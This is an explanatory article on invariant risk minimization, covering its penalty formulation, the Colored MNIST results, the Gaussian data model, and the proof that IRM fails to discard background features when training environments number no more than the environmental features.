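# The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization: When Invariance Penalties Fail

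## What invariant risk minimization is meant to do

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models on data from several sources so that they also work on data from a new source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* to keep models from relying on accidental correlations in their training data. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, under a simple model of such data, IRM often fails to remove this reliance and then does no better than ordinary training.

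### Why ordinary training picks up the grass

The usual example is a cow that an image classifier recognizes in a pasture but not on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. The tagger labeled cows on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach photograph, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal, and for another, the closest label was "mammal". The paper's main experiment used images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. A classifier trained on ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19% of animal images from those locations and 41% from nine new ones.

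Arjovsky and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most training pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, and the trained network fails on cows on a sandy beach. Later papers, including *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020), wrongly credit Beery and colleagues with training such a network.

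The cause lies in what the training procedure rewards. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the default in machine learning, pools all the training examples and picks the predictor f with the lowest average loss:

minimize over f: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n inputs (a photograph), yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a loss function that measures how far the prediction is from the label. The formula doesn't distinguish the animal from the background, so using any property of the photograph that helps predict the label lowers the average loss. If future photographs came from the same distribution as the training set, it would be right to use the grass.

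Arjovsky and colleagues also point out that a large network can fit its training data in many ways, and that the usual training methods tend towards the simplest. A patch of green texture is easier to detect than the outline of a cow. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the IRM paper's four authors, describes a network that ends up labeling green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels, and memorizing the few training pictures that break the pattern. It reaches zero training error but fails on every new cow on a beach.

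In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that whether more photographs help depends on where the correlation between background and label comes from. If the relation between the whole input and the label is the same everywhere, and only the mix of inputs changes (covariate shift), ERM and IRM arrive at the same predictor. If a hidden factor influences both the background and the label, or the label influences the background, ERM keeps using the background in the models they studied, even with infinite data.

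### Environments, interventions and causes

Arjovsky and colleagues start with the NIST collection of handwritten digits, which came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, a version of this collection, mixed data from different writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other, which discarded the information about what stays stable from one writer to the next. IRM relies on that information, so it keeps the sources separate. Each source is an environment, a body of data that shares the mechanism of interest with the others but differs from them in other respects.

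Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on pasture, and 90% in another. Grass predicts "cow" in both countries, but with a different strength in each, while cows have the same shape in both. That difference is the clue. The aim is a predictor with a low loss in the worst environment that could arise, including environments absent from training:

minimize over f: max over e of Rᵉ(f)

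where Rᵉ(f) is the expected loss of f in environment e.

Some limit on what "could arise" is necessary, and causal theory supplies it. A structural causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others alone. Each environment is then the same model under a different intervention. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with three variables:

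X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from its cause, X₁, which corresponds to the cow's shape, and its effect, X₂, which corresponds to the grass. The value of σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other.

A least-squares regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. A regression on both variables gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1), or 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. ERM on an equal mixture of the two environments gives intermediate weights of 0.06 and 0.94. Its mean squared error on the training data is 0.94, against 15 for the rule that uses X₁ alone, so by the measure that ERM minimizes, the effect X₂ is a far better predictor than the cause X₁. If an intervention then sets X₂ to one million, the ERM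 prediction is off by roughly 940,000, while the error of the X₁ rule does not change.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, had already built a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction on this idea. They assume that interventions may change anything except the mechanism that produces the target from its direct causes, so the distribution of the target given those causes is the same in every environment. The procedure regresses the target on every subset of the measured variables and tests whether each regression's errors look alike across environments. It reports only the variables common to all the subsets that pass. The true set of direct causes passes with high probability, and when it does, every reported variable is a true cause. The analyst does not have to know which variables the interventions touched. If the environments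 are identical, even the empty subset passes, so the procedure reports no causes.

In the talk that accompanied their paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues said that a predictor that uses only the target's direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case loss, because every predictor that uses anything else fails under some intervention.

Invariant causal prediction is hard to apply to photographs. It looks for causes among the measured variables, which in a photograph are pixels, and no pixel causes an animal to be a cow. It also tests subsets of the variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each added variable. Its test on the errors is stricter than necessary. In the three-variable example, the noise in Y differs between environments, so the procedure would reject even the correct answer.

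### The constrained problem

IRM replaces the search over subsets of variables with a search over representations that a network can learn. The predictor has two parts. The featurizer Φ maps the input to a representation, and the classifier w, in practice a linear rule, turns the representation into a prediction. The problem is:

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w′ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w′, for every training environment e

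The sum runs over the training environments, w ∘ Φ means "apply Φ, then w", and w′ stands for any alternative classifier. The first line is ERM, except for how it weights the environments. The second line adds the requirement that, with Φ fixed, no classifier trained on a single training environment could do better than w in that environment. Each constraint contains its own minimization, so this is a two-level problem. A predictor that satisfies the constraints is called feasible.

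The constraint rules out a Φ that encodes only the background color. If cows and camels are equally common, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass, a green background means an 80% chance of a cow in the first country and a 90% chance in the second. No single w gives both probabilities, so this Φ is infeasible. For common loss functions and an unrestricted w, the constraint is equivalent to requiring that the expected label given the representation, E[Y | Φ(X)], be equal across the training environments. A representation that carries no information can also satisfy this if the label is equally frequent in every environment, which is one reason the loss in the first line is needed.

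When several candidates pass the test, invariant causal prediction, the older method, keeps only what they share. IRM instead takes the candidate with the lowest training loss. So if a feature like the grass gets past the constraint, the objective favors the predictor that uses it.

### The penalty that people actually use

The two-level problem is very hard to solve for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty and called the result IRMv1:

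minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w | w=1.0} Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ]

Φ now outputs the prediction itself, which in a two-class problem is a single number, the log-odds. The classifier w is now a multiplier, which can be fixed at 1.0 because Φ can absorb any rescaling of w. Here ∇ is the derivative of environment e's loss with respect to that multiplier. If scaling all the predictions up or down would lower the loss in environment e, the derivative is not zero and the objective adds its square. The weight λ ranges from zero, which gives ERM, to infinity. A zero penalty is a weaker condition than the original constraint, since some predictors that are not invariant also have zero penalty.

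In the three-variable example, the ERM predictor has weights of 0.06 and 0.94. Its derivative is +0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second, so smaller predictions would reduce the loss in the first and larger ones would reduce it in the second. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, as they must at the ERM optimum, but IRMv1 squares them before adding them, which gives a penalty of 0.69. The rule that uses X₁ alone has a derivative of zero in both environments, so it has no penalty. However, its summed loss is 30, against 1.9 for ERM, so it scores better than the ERM predictor only when λ exceeds about 41.

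As λ grows further, only linear predictors with zero penalty in both environments remain candidates. Two predictors qualify: "predict X₁", with a summed loss of 30, and "always predict 0", with a summed loss of 60. IRMv1 therefore selects "predict X₁", which uses the cause, as its designers intended.

### Colored MNIST

The test that made the method well known is an image version of the same set-up. Arjovsky and colleagues took the MNIST digits and gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped the label at random in 25% of cases, so a classifier that read every digit correctly would match the final label only 75% of the time. Finally, they colored each image red or green according to the final label, but the color disagreed with the label in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

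Color is therefore the better guide in training, right 85% of the time on average against 75% for the digit. In the test environment it is right 10% of the time. A test environment of this kind, where the correlation has the opposite sign from training, is a reversed environment. The accuracies, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
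| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Ideal invariant model | 75 | 75 |

ERM did much worse than random guessing on the test images. IRM's accuracy was about six percentage points below that of a model that had no access to color. "Invariant Risk Minimization" reports that the IRM model was not fully invariant, possibly because there were too few examples at the extremes of its output to estimate the remaining differences between environments.

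This is strong evidence that the penalty can work, but weaker evidence that it will work elsewhere, because the experimenters knew which property was misleading and built two environments that differed in exactly that property. The same approach also works on text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted misleading cues in book reviews, news articles and film plots. In one variant, an inserted word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. They trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. IRMv1 beat ERM on the reversed test by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points in all nine combinations of dataset and type of cue, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data.

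In all nine, the experimenters had again made the cue vary between environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a misleading feature can also look invariant if the environments do not vary the right factor. Lopez-Paz himself now writes that there was limited evidence that IRM was better than ERM.

### Which invariance?

IRM requires the relation between the representation Φ(X) and the label to be the same in every source, but lets the distribution of Φ(X) vary. It is easy to confuse with older domain adaptation methods that are also described in terms of invariance. Those methods aim to adapt a model to one particular target source, and many of them look for a representation whose distribution is the same in every source.

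A classifier that recognizes animals perfectly by their shape is equally reliable in a country with as many cows as camels and in one with nine cows to every camel, so IRM accepts it. But its shape feature indicates "cow" half the time in the first country and 90% of the time in the second, so a method that matches feature distributions has to reject it. If the matched classifier is perfect in the first country, it must also label half the animals in the second as cows, which limits its accuracy there to 60%. (Arjovsky and colleagues use the same frequencies but put the best possible accuracy at 20%.) Matching would also reject the true cause X₁ in the three-variable example, because its variance doubles from one environment to the other.

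Some methods match the distribution of the features within each class instead. Arjovsky and colleagues grant that this could do as well as IRM on Colored MNIST, where the digits and the share of each label are the same in all environments. It would fail if the mix of digits changed. Rosenfeld and colleagues define invariant features more strictly than IRM requires. The joint distribution of feature and label must be the same in every environment, so such features pass all of these tests.

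### Few environments, few samples

Lopez-Paz calls the IRM problem "doubly underspecified" in practice, because training covers only some of the possible environments and only a finite number of examples from each.

These shortages need different remedies. With a hundred photographs from each of two countries, the estimates of how often cows stand on grass will be rough, and noise may hide the difference between 80% and 90%. More photographs from the same two countries fix that. But suppose a wooden fence appears behind 70% of the cows and 20% of the camels in both countries, and behind no cows in a third. In data from the first two, the fence satisfies the invariance condition as well as the cow's shape does. Only data from another country can change this, however many photographs are added from the first two.

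Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee covers only linear models and requires a number of environments that grows with the size of the representation, though they reported that two were often enough in experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues study what happens when there are too few environments. They assume infinitely many samples from each of a finite number E of training environments, so the failures they prove come from the objective and the environments available to it, and more data from those environments would not fix them.

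## The data model and what it assumes

Any proof about which predictor IRM selects needs an exact account of how the data arise. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend a Gaussian model from earlier work on robustness, and their version is simple enough to work out the best predictor by hand.

### From label to photograph

The model produces each example in environment e as follows:

y = +1 with probability η, otherwise −1

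z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I)

z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I)

x = f(z_c, z_e)

In the cow example, y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The invariant features z_c are d_c numbers that describe the animal, and the environmental features z_e are d_e numbers that describe the background. N(m, s² I) is the Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance s² in every direction, so the invariant features of cows scatter around μ_c and those of camels around −μ_c. The function f turns z_c and z_e into the photograph x. The learner is given x, y and the environment each example came from, but not z_c or z_e.

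The function f must be injective, meaning that no two sets of features give the same photograph, so some function could in principle recover the features from the pixels. Otherwise, f can be as complicated as the process that turns a scene into an image.

In the model, η, μ_c, σ_c² and f are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e² vary between environments without limit. Grass, for example, can be a strong sign of a cow in one country, a weak one in another and a sign of a camel in a third. For images, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect E < d_c ≪ d_e, meaning a handful of environments, more invariant features than environments, and far more environmental features than invariant ones.

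### The optimal invariant predictor

Suppose someone could read z_c off the photograph and wanted the best possible guess of y from it. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a cow are the log-odds before seeing the photograph plus the log of the ratio of the two Gaussian densities:

log [P(y = +1 | z_c) / P(y = −1 | z_c)] = log [η/(1−η)] + (‖z_c + μ_c‖² − ‖z_c − μ_c‖²) / (2σ_c²)

When the squares are multiplied out, everything cancels except the cross terms, which add up to 4μ_c·z_c. This leaves

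log-odds = β_0 + β_c·z_c, with β_c = 2μ_c/σ_c² and β_0 = log [η/(1−η)]

The optimal invariant predictor consists of a featurizer that recovers z_c and drops z_e, and a classifier with these weights. Every quantity in the formula is the same in all environments, so the predictor is too. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, note that the predictor is unique but the featurizer and classifier are not, since doubling the features and halving the weights gives the same predictor.

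The definition asks for all the invariant features, which rules out the empty representation that the IRM constraint alone would let through.

The Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest errors in a given environment, also uses the background. Because z_c and z_e are independent given the label, their contributions to the log-odds add up, so the Bayes classifier has the extra term (2μ_e/σ_e²)·z_e, which is different in every environment.

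Suppose there is one invariant feature, z_c, and one environmental feature, z_e, with equal numbers of cows and camels, variances of 1, μ_c = 1 and μ_e = 2. The optimal invariant predictor gives z_c a weight of 2 and is right 84.1% of the time. The Bayes classifier adds z_e with a weight of 4 and is right 98.7% of the time. In the reversed environment, where μ_e = −2, the first predictor is still right 84.1% of the time, but the accuracy of the second falls to 9.0%.

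### Cause, effect and the word "spurious"

The formulas generate the label first, as if being a cow caused the animal's shape. One could equally generate z_c first, from the mixture of the two Gaussians, and then choose y at random with log-odds β_0 + β_c·z_c. Both orders give the same joint distribution of z_c and y, so data can't tell them apart. In the second order, the animal's features cause the label and the label causes the background features, as in the three-variable example (X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂). Rosenfeld and colleagues put the label first because they find it more intuitive. In their talk, they described the model as purely statistical, and the proofs rely on the relation between z_c and y being stable, whichever causes the other.

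Most of this literature calls features like z_e "spurious", but Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word. In the first version of their paper, they explained that a spurious correlation was historically one that appears by chance and would vanish with more samples, or one that comes from an unobserved common cause. Neither meaning applies here, because the samples are unlimited and the label itself influences z_e.

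Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 65 papers in the first round of a literature survey and found very few that defined spuriousness causally. Researchers mostly judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, carried over to new data, resembled what a person would use, or did harm. Bell and Wang also give an example of a correlation that is spurious in the statistical sense but dependable. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so each predicts the other. The environmental features, by contrast, have a real connection to the label, but it can't be relied on elsewhere.

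### Simplifications that could be dropped

Rosenfeld and colleagues say they placed the two class means at +μ and −μ only to keep the algebra short. None of their proofs requires the means to be opposite.

When f is linear, the proofs depend on the features being Gaussian. A linear combination of Gaussian features is also Gaussian, and the proofs use this to get an exact formula for the best classifier on top of any linear featurizer. When f is non-linear, the Gaussian assumption is only a convenience. The argument needs only that most samples lie near their mean, and it allows variances that differ by direction.

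The linear model also gives z_e the same variance in every direction. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) replaces this assumption with arbitrary covariances plus random noise. IRM can still fail whenever there are no more environments than environmental features, so the failure does not depend on equal variances.

### Assumptions that carry weight

**A fixed share of each label.** The classifier's constant term β_0 is the log-odds of a cow before anyone looks at the photograph. It is 0 where cows and camels are equally common and about 2.2 where there are nine cows to every camel. If η differed between environments, no single classifier on top of z_c would be optimal in all of them, and the IRM constraint would reject even the right features. Lopez-Paz writes the constraint as a requirement that the label be independent of the environment given the representation,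 which fails here for the same reason. (The perfect shape classifier discussed earlier survives a change in the mix of animals because it leaves no doubt for the base rate to settle. With overlapping Gaussians there is always some doubt.)

The model assumes that f, the function from latent features to inputs, is the same in every environment. This assumption fails if photographers in one country use a camera that renders colors differently, because the same animal and background then give different pixels there. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski later dropped the assumption in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022), which gives each environment its own transformation from latent features to inputs, such as a different image style, and treats the IRM setting as the special case in which all the transformations are equal.

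The model assumes that z_c and z_e are **independent given the label**. Among cows, for example, the animal's features are unrelated to its background. This is why the weight on z_c stays at 2μ_c/σ_c² when the classifier also has access to z_e. If z_c and z_e had a correlation of 0.5 within each class in the one-feature example, the best weight on z_c would fall from 2 to 0 in the environment with μ_e = 2, and to 1.33 in one with μ_e = 1. The optimal invariant predictor would be unaffected because it doesn't use z_e, but the proofs about predictors that mix the two kinds of feature would need different algebra.

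The data model assumes that the learner knows which environment each example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows what happens without that knowledge, using two yes-or-no features that match the label 75% and 85% of the time in the pooled data. In one version of the example, the 75% feature is stable across environments, while the 85% feature matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second version, the 85% feature is stable, while the 75% feature matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The pooled data are identical in both versions, so any method that uses only the pooled data must get at least one version wrong.

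One experiment compared IRM, which was given the environments, with a method that infers them from the data. It used Colored MNIST and a reversed dataset in which color, not digit shape, was the stable feature. IRM scored 66.4% on the Colored MNIST test set and 84.7% on the reversed one, while the other method scored 67.2% and 17.8%. That method did well only where its built-in assumption about which feature was stable was correct.

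Lopez-Paz regards the lack of any recipe for choosing the environments in the first place as a central obstacle for the whole field.

The model assumes unlimited samples. The negative results therefore don't depend on sampling noise, but the positive results are weaker, because a guarantee that holds with infinite data may need an impractical amount of it. Wang et al. and Chen et al. also make this assumption and compare methods by how many environments each needs.

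### Why the worst case is the goal

Rosenfeld and colleagues keep the worst-case goal of the original IRM paper. For a low average risk across environments, they consider ERM sufficient.

The optimal invariant predictor is the best possible by this standard. In an environment with μ_e = 0, the background carries no information about the label, so no predictor can beat the optimal invariant predictor there. Since the optimal invariant predictor has the same risk in every environment, no predictor can have a lower worst-case risk. If a linear predictor gives z_e any nonzero weight b, an environment with μ_e = −t·b lowers the scores of cows and raises those of camels by t‖b‖², and the predictor's accuracy falls to zero as t grows.

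This conclusion depends on placing no limit on μ_e, so a country where grass is overwhelming evidence for a camel counts as much as one that resembles the training data. Protecting against such countries can also greatly reduce accuracy on data like the training data. In a simulation with three invariant and six environmental features, Rosenfeld and colleagues chose the parameters so that the invariant features gave an accuracy of 71.9%, while the environmental features allowed 99.8% on such data. Someone who expects only moderate changes might reasonably prefer to keep using the background.

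Later work softens the goal. Chen and colleagues test on one reversed environment for each training environment, replacing μ_e with −μ_e and leaving everything else unchanged. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves list having to discard informative features as a drawback of invariance. The worst case they consider allows any change in directions where the training environments already differ, but only limited change in new directions.

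*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) goes further and uses the unstable features as well. Its method uses the stable features to label the new environment's data provisionally, then learns from those labels how the unstable features behave there. The paper proves that this can work without any true labels from the new environment if the two kinds of feature are independent given the label, which the Gaussian model already assumes. However, the method requires unlabeled data from the new environment, and IRM is meant for cases where there are none.

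### A reassuring result that guarantees little

Before turning to the failures, Rosenfeld and colleagues state a result in IRM's favor. The optimal invariant predictor is a stationary point of the IRM objective, meaning that the objective's slope is zero there (Proposition 4.1).

The proof starts with the classifier. For the logistic loss, the slope with respect to each weight is the average of the prediction error times the corresponding feature, where the error is the predicted probability of a cow minus the label (1 for a cow, 0 otherwise). The optimal invariant predictor outputs the true probability given z_c, so its errors average to zero at every value of z_c in every environment, and the IRM constraint holds. For the featurizer, the slope is the average of the same error times how much the adjustment changes the score, and the proof again relies on the errors cancelling at each value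 of z_c.

That second cancellation works only if the change in the score depends on z_c alone. It fails if an adjustment mixes a little of the background into the animal's features, because cows and camels with the same z_c tend to have different backgrounds. Suppose μ_c = 1, the variances are 1, cows and camels are equally common, and two environmental features have means (2, 1) in one training environment and (1, 2) in the other. Their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both. Adding 1% of that sum to z_c gives a feature with the same distribution in both environments, so one classifier is optimal in both and the constraint still holds. But accuracy rises from 84.1% to 84.8%, and for small amounts the loss falls in proportion to the amount added, so the slope in that direction is not zero. The proposition as stated therefore needs either a featurizer that cannot mix features this way or enough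 training environments that such mixing violates the constraint.

Even where the result holds, it guarantees very little. A stationary point can be a minimum, a maximum or neither. By the same calculation, a predictor that ignores the photograph and always outputs the base rate is also a stationary point, because its features and weights are all zero, which makes every slope zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves call the result misleading. A zero slope at one feasible predictor doesn't rule out another feasible predictor that relies on the grass and has a lower training loss.

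## How many environments the linear case needs

When f is linear, whether such a predictor exists depends mainly on a count. Rosenfeld and colleagues compare E, the number of training environments, with d_e, the number of environmental features. Their Theorem 5.1 has two parts:

- If E ≤ d_e and the environmental means μ_e are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), then some linear featurizer uses the environmental features, satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor.
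- If E > d_e, and the means and variances meet two further conditions, then every feasible linear featurizer ignores the environmental features, unless its classifier is zero and the predictor ignores the input altogether.

By Corollary 5.2, solving the IRM problem exactly gives the optimal invariant predictor when E > d_e and a different predictor when E ≤ d_e, whether risk means the logistic loss or the error rate. For example, if each country is one environment and it takes 1,000 numbers to describe the background of a photograph, IRM needs photographs from at least 1,001 countries.

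### A background feature with the same best weight everywhere

Because f is linear and injective, any linear function of z_c and z_e is also a linear function of the photograph. A linear featurizer can therefore be written as Φ(x) = A z_c + B z_e for some matrices A and B, and IRM succeeds if it ends up with B = 0.

The proof of failure builds a feasible featurizer with B ≠ 0. Take a direction p of length one and the single background feature p·z_e. In environment e this feature has mean y(p·μ_e) and variance σ_e², so by the same log-odds calculation that gave β_c, its best weight is

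2(p·μ_e)/σ_e²

The IRM constraint lets the distribution of the feature vary as long as this weight stays the same. So it is enough to find a p and a constant m with

p·μ_e = σ_e² m in every training environment

The best weight is then 2m everywhere.

We can find p by first solving for a vector q, of any length, with q·μ_e = σ_e² for every e. This is a system of E linear equations in d_e unknowns, and it always has a solution if the means are linearly independent, which requires E ≤ d_e. Dividing q by its length gives p, and m = 1/‖q‖. If there are several solutions, the shortest q gives the largest m.

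Now let the featurizer output z_c and p·z_e. The two are independent given the label, so the best weights on z_c are still β_c, and the same classifier, with weights β_c on z_c and 2m on p·z_e and constant term β_0, is optimal in every training environment. The featurizer is therefore feasible.

It also has a lower risk. The classifier is the Bayes classifier for z_c and p·z_e together, while the optimal invariant predictor uses z_c alone. When both labels are equally common, its accuracy in environment e is

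F(√(‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² + σ_e² m²))

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The optimal invariant predictor's accuracy is the same expression without the second term. No predictor that uses only z_c can do better than the optimal invariant predictor, so the global minimum of the IRM objective has to use the background.

This happens for almost any choice of means, because means drawn from any continuous distribution are linearly independent with probability one whenever E ≤ d_e. Having fewer environments makes the problem worse. Each missing environment removes an equation, so the shortest q can only get shorter, which makes m larger and the background feature more useful in training. With a single environment, every featurizer is feasible, so IRM is the same as ERM.

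### Two countries, then three

Suppose there is one invariant feature with μ_c = 1, two environmental features, equal numbers of cows and camels, and variances of 1 throughout. The two training environments have

μ_1 = (3, 1) and μ_2 = (1, 3)

The equations for q are 3q₁ + q₂ = 1 and q₁ + 3q₂ = 1, so q = (1/4, 1/4). Its length is about 0.354, which gives p = (1, 1)/√2 and m ≈ 2.83. The best weight on p·z_e is about 5.66 in both countries, or a weight of 4 on each background feature. The whole predictor is

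score = 2z_c + 4z_e1 + 4z_e2

where z_e1 and z_e2 are the two background features. For a cow in either training environment, this score has mean 18 and standard deviation 6. If both means are negated, the mean falls to −14 and the standard deviation stays at 6.

| Environment | μ_e | Optimal invariant predictor, accuracy (%) | Predictor with the background, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | (3, 1) | 84.1 | 99.9 |
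| Second training environment | (1, 3) | 84.1 | 99.9 |
| Reversed | (−3, −1) or (−1, −3) | 84.1 | 1.0 |

In this example IRM and ERM give the same predictor. The two environments are mirror images, so ERM must give the two background features equal weight, and the best predictor that does so is the one in the table. It is also the IRM solution, because it satisfies the constraint and has the lowest training loss of any linear predictor.

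Without the symmetry, ERM and IRM choose different predictors, but IRM still fails. With μ_2 = (1, 2) instead of (1, 3), the ERM predictor violates the IRM constraint. The best predictor that satisfies the constraint gives the background features weights of 2 and 4. Its accuracy is 99.3% in both training environments and 5.1% after the reversal.

The solution can also be drawn as an intersection of circles. If u is the pair of weights on the background features, then u is optimal in environment e without rescaling when σ_e²‖u‖² = 2u·μ_e. This equation describes a circle through the origin, centered at μ_e/σ_e². In the symmetric example, the circles are centered at (3, 1) and (1, 3). They cross at (4, 4) and at the origin, where the predictor ignores the background.

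With more environmental features, the circles become spheres, and each extra sphere usually lowers the dimension of their intersection by one. Arjovsky and colleagues described a similar geometry for the squared loss, with ellipsoids instead of spheres. Chen and colleagues also use ellipsoids to extend the failure to arbitrary covariances plus noise. They prove that d_e such surfaces almost always meet in an even number of points, so there must be another besides the origin.

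Suppose we add a third country with μ_3 = (2, −1). Its circle passes through the origin but misses (4, 4), so the best weight on p·z_e there is 1.41, not 5.66. The old predictor is right 84.1% of the time in the third country, but a classifier retrained there on the same two features would reach 89.0%, so the featurizer is no longer feasible.

Even if one p fails, a featurizer might still use the background by blending it with the animal into a single feature, so a proof is needed to rule out such blends.

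### Why enough environments remove the background

For two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance, the best weights are twice the inverse covariance times the mean. Let w be a classifier that is optimal on top of A z_c + B z_e in every environment. Then, for every e,

(σ_c² AAᵀ + σ_e² BBᵀ) w = 2(Aμ_c + Bμ_e)

Moving the terms that involve B to one side gives equation (12) of the paper:

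σ_e² BBᵀw − 2Bμ_e = 2Aμ_c − σ_c² AAᵀw

Nothing on the right depends on the environment, so the left side must be the same in all of them.

If all the environmental variances are equal, the rest is short. The term σ_e² BBᵀw is then the same everywhere, and subtracting the equation for environment j from the one for environment i leaves

B(μ_i − μ_j) = 0

In the example, μ_1 − μ_2 = (2, −2) and μ_1 − μ_3 = (1, 2). These vectors are not parallel, so they span the plane, and a matrix that sends both to zero must be zero. In general, d_e + 1 mean vectors give d_e differences. If the differences are linearly independent, B = 0.

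Rosenfeld and colleagues' own proof is meant for unequal variances. Call the right side of equation (12) v. Since E > d_e, at least one mean, μ_a, is a weighted sum of others, μ_a = Σ αᵢμᵢ. Substituting this into equation (12) gives

(σ_a² − Σ αᵢσᵢ²) BBᵀw = (1 − Σ αᵢ) v

The two non-degeneracy conditions come in at this point. Condition (9) says that the weights αᵢ do not add up to 1, so both sides can be divided by 1 − Σ αᵢ. That makes v a multiple of BBᵀw, with the factor

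(σ_a² − Σ αᵢσᵢ²)/(1 − Σ αᵢ)

Under condition (10), this factor differs between at least two environments. But v and BBᵀw are the same in every environment, so both must be zero. Equation (12) then reduces to Bμ_e = 0 for every e, and because the means span the whole space of environmental features, B = 0. Every feasible predictor with a nonzero classifier therefore uses z_c alone, and the best of these is the optimal invariant predictor.

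If every σ_e² equals σ², the factor is always σ², which violates condition (10) as written. The subtraction still gives B = 0, so the condition is not necessary. Wang and colleagues also point out that the condition implies unequal variances in at least two environments.

A more serious problem is that the proof does not cover the threshold case, E = d_e + 1. With that many environments in general position, the means satisfy only one linear relation, up to rescaling, so the factor is the same whichever mean is written in terms of the others. Condition (10) therefore cannot hold.

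With unequal variances, the conclusion can fail even when E > d_e. Suppose there are two countries and one environmental feature, so E = 2 and d_e = 1. The environmental feature has mean 2 and variance 1 in the first country, and mean 3 and variance 3 in the second. If μ_c and σ_c² are both 1, the blended feature 3z_c + z_e for cows has mean 5 and variance 10 in the first country, and mean 6 and variance 12 in the second. Twice the mean over the variance is 1 in both countries, so the blended feature is feasible.

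This predictor is right 94.3% of the time in the first country and 95.8% in the second, compared with 84.1% for the optimal invariant predictor. It also has the lower logistic loss, so IRM selects it. When the environmental means are negated, its accuracy drops to 62.4% and 50%. Slightly different means and variances allow a similar blend, so the example is not one of the isolated, probability-zero exceptions to the theorem.

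A third country with mean 1 and variance 1 rules out every such blend. With d_e + 2 environments there is more than one linear relation among the means, and the factors almost always differ. (Read literally, condition (9) would then fail, because among that many means some weighted sum always has weights adding up to 1. The proof needs the condition only for sums of d_e means.)

The corrected threshold is d_e + 1 environments when the variances are equal. When they are not, a general guarantee requires d_e + 2. For photographs with thousands of background features, one more environment makes no practical difference. The correction does not affect the negative half of the theorem.

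### The count in the original paper

Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that enough environments make a linear IRM solution invariant everywhere. If the input has d dimensions and the featurizer has rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs, their Theorem 9 asks for at least

d − r + d/r

environments in "linear general position", a condition that limits how far the environments duplicate one another. Suppose the input has no more dimensions than there are features, so d = d_c + d_e, and the featurizer keeps exactly the invariant ones, so r = d_c. The count becomes d_e + 1 + d_e/d_c. In the example with one invariant and two environmental features, that is five environments, where three are enough.

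The difference grows when the input has many more dimensions than the features that generate it. If three invariant and six environmental features generate a 784-pixel image, and the featurizer has rank 3, the formula gives 1,043 environments. Reducing the pixels first to the nine dimensions that the images occupy would lower this number. In the Gaussian analysis, the number of environments needed depends on the number of environmental features, not pixels.

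Rosenfeld and colleagues raise two further objections. Theorem 9 takes the rank of the featurizer as given, but no result connects that rank to the IRM objective, so the theorem doesn't determine how many environments the actual solution needs. The theorem also gives only a sufficient number, and before their paper there was no result on what IRM does with fewer.

The older theorem requires more environments partly because it assumes less, and so it covers more kinds of data. It applies to regression, does not require Gaussian features, and allows the non-causal variables to be correlated in any way with the causal ones and with the noise in the label.

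Arjovsky and colleagues called their count pessimistic. They suspected that two environments are enough when only the causal representation can give the same predictions in both. Colored MNIST, which has two training environments and one misleading property (color), fits that description. The rule E > d_e would also predict success there, although an image classifier is not a linear Gaussian model.

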